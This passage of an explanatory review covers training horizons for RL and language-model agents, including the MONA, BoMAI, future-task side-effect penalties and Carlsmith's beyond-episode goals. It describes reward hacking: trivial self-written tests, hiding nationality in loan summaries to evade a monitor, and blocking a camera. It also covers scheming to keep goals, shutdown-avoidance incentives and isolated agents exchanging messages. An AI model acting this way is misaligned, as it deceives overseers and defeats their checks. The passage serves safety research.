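Some models also shorten their context early. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) studied agents that decide when to compact their context. When told to consider this only at 85% of the limit, most waited until near that point. Without the instruction, Claude Opus first compacted its context at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget, and Kimi at 29%. The paper points to training that encourages models to keep their context short.

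Compacting the context does not end the task, but it can discard useful details. In ChainSWE, switching from the developers' code to the agent's own reduced success by a relative 40% for agents that summarised older messages and 33% for agents that kept them all.

A model that abandons a solvable puzzle gains nothing, unlike the hopper, which earned extra reward by diving at its time limit. Igbinedion and colleagues link the model's behaviour to poor estimates of length. Models overestimated their token use by about 24% when they made these claims and underestimated it by 19% when they did not. A limit like VerlTool's 20 minutes could still teach an agent to hurry, because an unfinished attempt earns 0. Neither experiment compared models trained with different limits, which would test this.

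### Whether disposable training causes the damage

These studies compare finished models, and none varies whether the reward during training stopped after one task, so they don't show that episodic training caused the damage.

The closest comparison in SWE-Milestone is between two OpenAI models. GPT 5.2-Codex, which is specialised for coding, scored 13.46%, while the general GPT 5.2 scored 23.30%. Deng and colleagues suggest that optimising a model for isolated coding tasks may not prepare it for long projects. But the two models may differ in many other ways, and the later GPT 5.3-Codex outscored both with 28.88%.

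Training data, weak tests and the models' limited ability explain the results equally well. A model may have learned repetitive code from examples, or it may not find every file that needs changing. In one ChainSWE case, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single file, missing edits outnumbered unnecessary ones by about nine to one. Better tests could catch many missing edits within the same episode, without rewarding the agent for later tasks.

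A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same chains of tasks, with the repository persisting between tasks for both. One copy's return would cover only the current task, while the other's would also include success on later tasks. This training would need a lot of computing resources. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that starting and managing containers takes large amounts of memory, processing power and storage even for single tasks. The second copy's reward for an early change would also depend on how well it handled every later task, making it harder to learn whether that change had helped.

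## Whether an agent should care what follows its episode

An agent whose return includes success on later tasks has a reason to leave its workspace in good order. It also has a reason to influence which tasks come next, who scores them and whether anyone switches it off. The owner of a robot or a software project mostly wants the first incentive, while AI safety researchers tend to worry more about the second. Some of them propose agents that ignore everything after a nearby cutoff.

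### Credit for tasks that might come next

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for discouraging damage without listing every kind of it. Penalizing wear requires a separate model for each part that can wear out, whereas this method needs only a set of tasks that someone might want done next, starting without a reset from whatever state the agent leaves behind. An agent that breaks a vase loses credit because it can no longer complete a future task such as putting flowers in it.

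On top of its ordinary reward, the agent receives an extra reward in each state s:

extra reward = β D(s) × [F₁V₁(s) + F₂V₂(s) + …]

Fᵢ is the probability that task i comes next. Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from s. If the task has become impossible, Vᵢ(s) is zero. D(s) is 1 in the last state of the current task and 1 − γ in every earlier state, because discounting is treated as random termination. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter. Krakovna and colleagues used the largest β they tried that still let the agent complete its current task.

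Suppose there are ten equally likely future tasks, each five steps away, and two of them need the vase. At γ = 0.99, the sum in brackets is 0.95 with the vase intact and 0.76 with it broken, so breaking it lowers the agent's total by about 0.19β. If the shortcut through the vase saves two steps on the way to a goal worth 1, it gains about 0.02. Going around the vase is better once β exceeds roughly 0.1.

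A simpler method rewards only the ability to return to the starting state, much like the reward for the reset policy in *Leave no Trace*. This fails when the task requires an irreversible step, because the agent then loses the whole reward whatever it does, and further damage brings no extra penalty.

The future-task reward has a different flaw in environments that change by themselves. In a test called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who eats it. No future task can involve the dish after that, so the agent earns more by taking it off the belt. To prevent such interference, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state s with a baseline state s′, the one the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. Without randomness, the value of each future task becomes

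Vᵢ(s, s′) = the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′)

The person eats the dish in the baseline, so the agent gets no extra reward for tasks that need the dish, whether or not it takes the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in environments without randomness, no policy can then earn more of the extra reward than doing nothing.

They tested the method in small grid worlds. In Box, the agent has to move a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, or take a slightly longer route that leaves it movable. In the coin test, two boxes stand between the agent and two coins. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode, counting interferences in Sushi and side effects in the other tests.

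| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents computed the extra reward exactly, which took too much memory with three boxes and three coins. When a neural network estimated the extra reward instead, the agent caused 1.04 side effects per episode in that setting, compared with 3 when it had no extra reward. It still broke the vase in about one in eight episodes.

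The baseline's starting point also matters. In another example from the paper, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the software restarts the baseline at every step, the broken vase becomes the default as soon as the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close it. Running the baseline from the start of the episode avoids this.

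Even with a baseline, this reward favours an agent that stays able to do future tasks. If people switched the agent off because of something it had done, it would lose credit for every future task, because an agent that had done nothing would still be running. Krakovna and colleagues leave open whether their method creates harmful incentives other than interference.

### An agent in a sealed room

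In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) take the opposite approach and try to make the outside world irrelevant to the agent. Their design, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0.

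BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It might be able to persuade the operator to act in the outside world, but every reward for that episode is fixed by the time the operator leaves. Even if the agent could gain power there, it therefore could not use that power to increase its reward for the episode.

This argument assumes that the agent correctly identifies where its rewards come from. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent might instead identify its reward with a number in the computer's memory, and plan for someone to alter that number after the door opens. They propose penalising each world model the agent considers for the memory it uses to predict events during an episode. A model of the room alone should need less memory than a model of the room and the world outside. They prove that, if this holds, a strong enough penalty makes it almost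 certain that the agent will eventually settle on a model in which outside events cannot affect its current rewards.

The proof gives no protection before that point. The algorithm also has to consider so many models of the world that no real computer could run it. And BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people could correct it by trial and error. But an agent that is indifferent to the outside world has no reason to avoid damaging it, including by giving advice that looks good today and fails next week.

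### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a short-sighted agent that can still work towards distant goals. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour its designers would reject, and particularly hacks that take several steps to set up. In MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the agent picks the action a that maximises

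immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. Training each action only on its immediate reward and this approval is equivalent to setting γ = 0. An action that prepares a hack two steps later gets no credit from the later reward, and gets approval only if the overseer thinks the action itself is useful.

Like a charge for wear, approval can discourage damage without giving the agent a long horizon, provided that the overseer sees the damage coming.

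Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. To leave room for improvement, the experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.

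In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing identical finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it, so the penalty was not what caused the hiding.

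The third setting is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent can push in both boxes if it first blocks the camera with one of them. Without discounting, it earns more this way if blocking takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that optimised one step at a time, with accurate approval, pushed in one box as intended. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the optimisation horizon, the agent began to block the camera.

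### What a short horizon gives up

When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval in the grid less accurate, agents with very short horizons failed to complete the task. Agents with somewhat longer horizons performed well without the hack, even when the approval was very noisy. A designer would have to find that range of horizons, which is harder when the hack is unknown.

In all three settings, the reward that MONA gave up came from behaviour nobody wanted. MONA would sacrifice useful performance where an agent could find a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. For a simulated hopper, the overseer would have to judge motor commands 125 times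 a second, so a program would have to do the approving.

Basing approval on actual results would avoid this limit, but it can bring back the hacks. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen model made a decision based on each summary, and the outcome served as the approval. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would use nationality. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) treats the choice between these kinds of approval as an open problem, because approval that depends entirely on outcomes turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

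MONA also cannot prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs. Farquhar and colleagues think today's systems probably don't need the method and recommend better monitoring first. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to check.

### Where the episode really ends

Both proposals rely on a cutoff after which an action's consequences do not affect training. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is any unit the designers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action during which its consequences can change the training updates, so that training directly penalises a model for ignoring them. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot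 exceed six months, though it may be much shorter.

The intuitive episode often differs from the period over which rewards count. For Wan and colleagues' continuing agents, a fall looked like the end of an attempt, but later rewards still counted. With language models, even the intuitive episode has no fixed length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that it usually ends when the model produces an end-of-response marker, so the model's policy determines its length.

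Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode leaves out consequences that affect training only through somebody's prediction of them. So a MONA agent's incentivized episode is a single step, even if its overseer thinks years ahead. Carlsmith admits that the concept is hard to make precise, and recommends examining each training process and testing it experimentally.

### Paying now for a better next episode

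*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents such a test, based on the prisoner's dilemma. The agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one, which it cannot observe.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
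| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But if each step counts as a separate episode, an agent that maximises only its current reward should defect. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 and counted frequent cooperation as a failure, because it meant training had rewarded the agent for something beyond its supposed horizon.

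A robot's owner might want it to give up some reward in one episode to benefit the next. By landing more softly, for example, the robot might earn slightly less reward now but start the next episode with a sounder leg. This has the same structure as cooperating in the test. The test therefore measures whether an agent disregards what follows its episode, and whether that is desirable depends on how the agent can affect the next episode.

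REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations with frequent replacement often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still used γ = 0. Selection over several steps favours learners that benefit from their own earlier cooperation. Selection can favour cooperation even with replacement after every step, because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, and so tends to have a higher reward.

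Q-learning with γ = 0 also cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. These runs had an artificial start, with one invented experience of a bad result from defecting and a first state set as if the agent had just cooperated. Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

Cooperation may persist because the algorithm keeps a table of the average reward for each action. When a cooperating agent starts to defect, it earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 at every further step, so the average for defecting soon drops and the agent switches back. If the agent alternated between about 14 cooperations and 2.3 defections, both actions would average about −0.07 and it would cooperate 86% of the time. This fits the failed runs, where both averages stayed near −0.07 and the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

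Krueger and colleagues then moved the learners between copies of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperated now improved the next reward of whichever learner took its place, and gained nothing itself. With this "context swapping", no Q-learning runs were mostly cooperative, and cooperation under population-based training fell nearly to the level seen without that training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement at every step, where cooperation still sometimes reached 20%. The method relies on the copies being unable to affect one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

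In a simulated news service, recommendations changed both what readers liked and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also sped up these changes, and swapping had no significant effect on them. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable there because the groups of readers become less alike, so what works for one group may not work for another.

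If a company rotated its policies among a fleet of robots, the policies would have no incentive to manipulate later episodes, but they would also have no incentive to hand over a robot in good condition. The company would have to penalize wear within each episode instead.

### Goals that extend past the episode

Training that rewards only what happens within an episode can still produce a model with longer-term aims. A model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, since both goals can earn the same reward. Carlsmith calls such aims beyond-episode goals. They matter for safety because a model with such a goal may seek high reward in training to keep that goal and gain power later. Its good behaviour in training would then be a poor guide to what it would do with more freedom.

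The main argument for expecting goals that extend past the episode is that goals do not naturally come with time limits. In Carlsmith's example, a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn to want the problem solved, and that goal does not expire after five minutes. Models may also measure time in words or simulated steps rather than hours, so even a time-limited goal could extend past the episode in calendar time. Humans are a loose precedent, since some people care about the next trillion years even though evolution never selected for that concern.

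Training gives no direct support to goals that concern what happens after the episode, and it penalises them whenever they reduce reward within it. For example, a model given five minutes to work on a maths problem scores worse if it spends them writing to future mathematicians. Designers can strengthen this pressure by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and penalising it if it accepts. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might refuse the trade to hide the goal.

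Carlsmith thinks longer episodes could raise the risk because they give a model practice in thinking about distant consequences. But a month-long episode still puts no direct pressure on a model to value anything after that month. He also sees a risk in rewarding short-term actions for their predicted long-term results. A model rewarded for whatever seems likely to increase next year's profit may come to want that profit. This concern also applies to MONA, because its approval is a prediction of long-term results. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, and they say a model could still pursue such hacks for other reasons.

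Recent experiments give some evidence that the span of a reward affects how a model plans. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compared trained agents with several ideal planners. Agents rewarded for each step behaved most like a planner that looks one step ahead, while agents rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like one that plans the whole task. This supports the idea behind short horizons, but an agent that resembles a short-sighted planner on a test could still have a longer-term goal that doesn't affect its behavior there.

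Views on today's models rest largely on argument. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from January 2026, reports early signs that models seek something like reward, and argues that related motives are about as plausible. For instance, a model might want each separate action reinforced, or it might want developers to deploy it regardless of the reward it gets, a goal that extends past any training episode. In a LessWrong post, Anders argues that the most likely kind of model seeks reward within the episode, because reinforcement learning favours such models. He thinks it moderately likely that models will instead seek reward beyond the episode and behave well in training to protect that goal.

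Even a model that wants only reward might care about what happens after its episode. Redwood Research asks whether someone could influence such a model by promising to reinforce its present actions long afterwards. Developers have fairly tight control over the rewards they give during training and deployment, but they cannot stop other people from making such offers.
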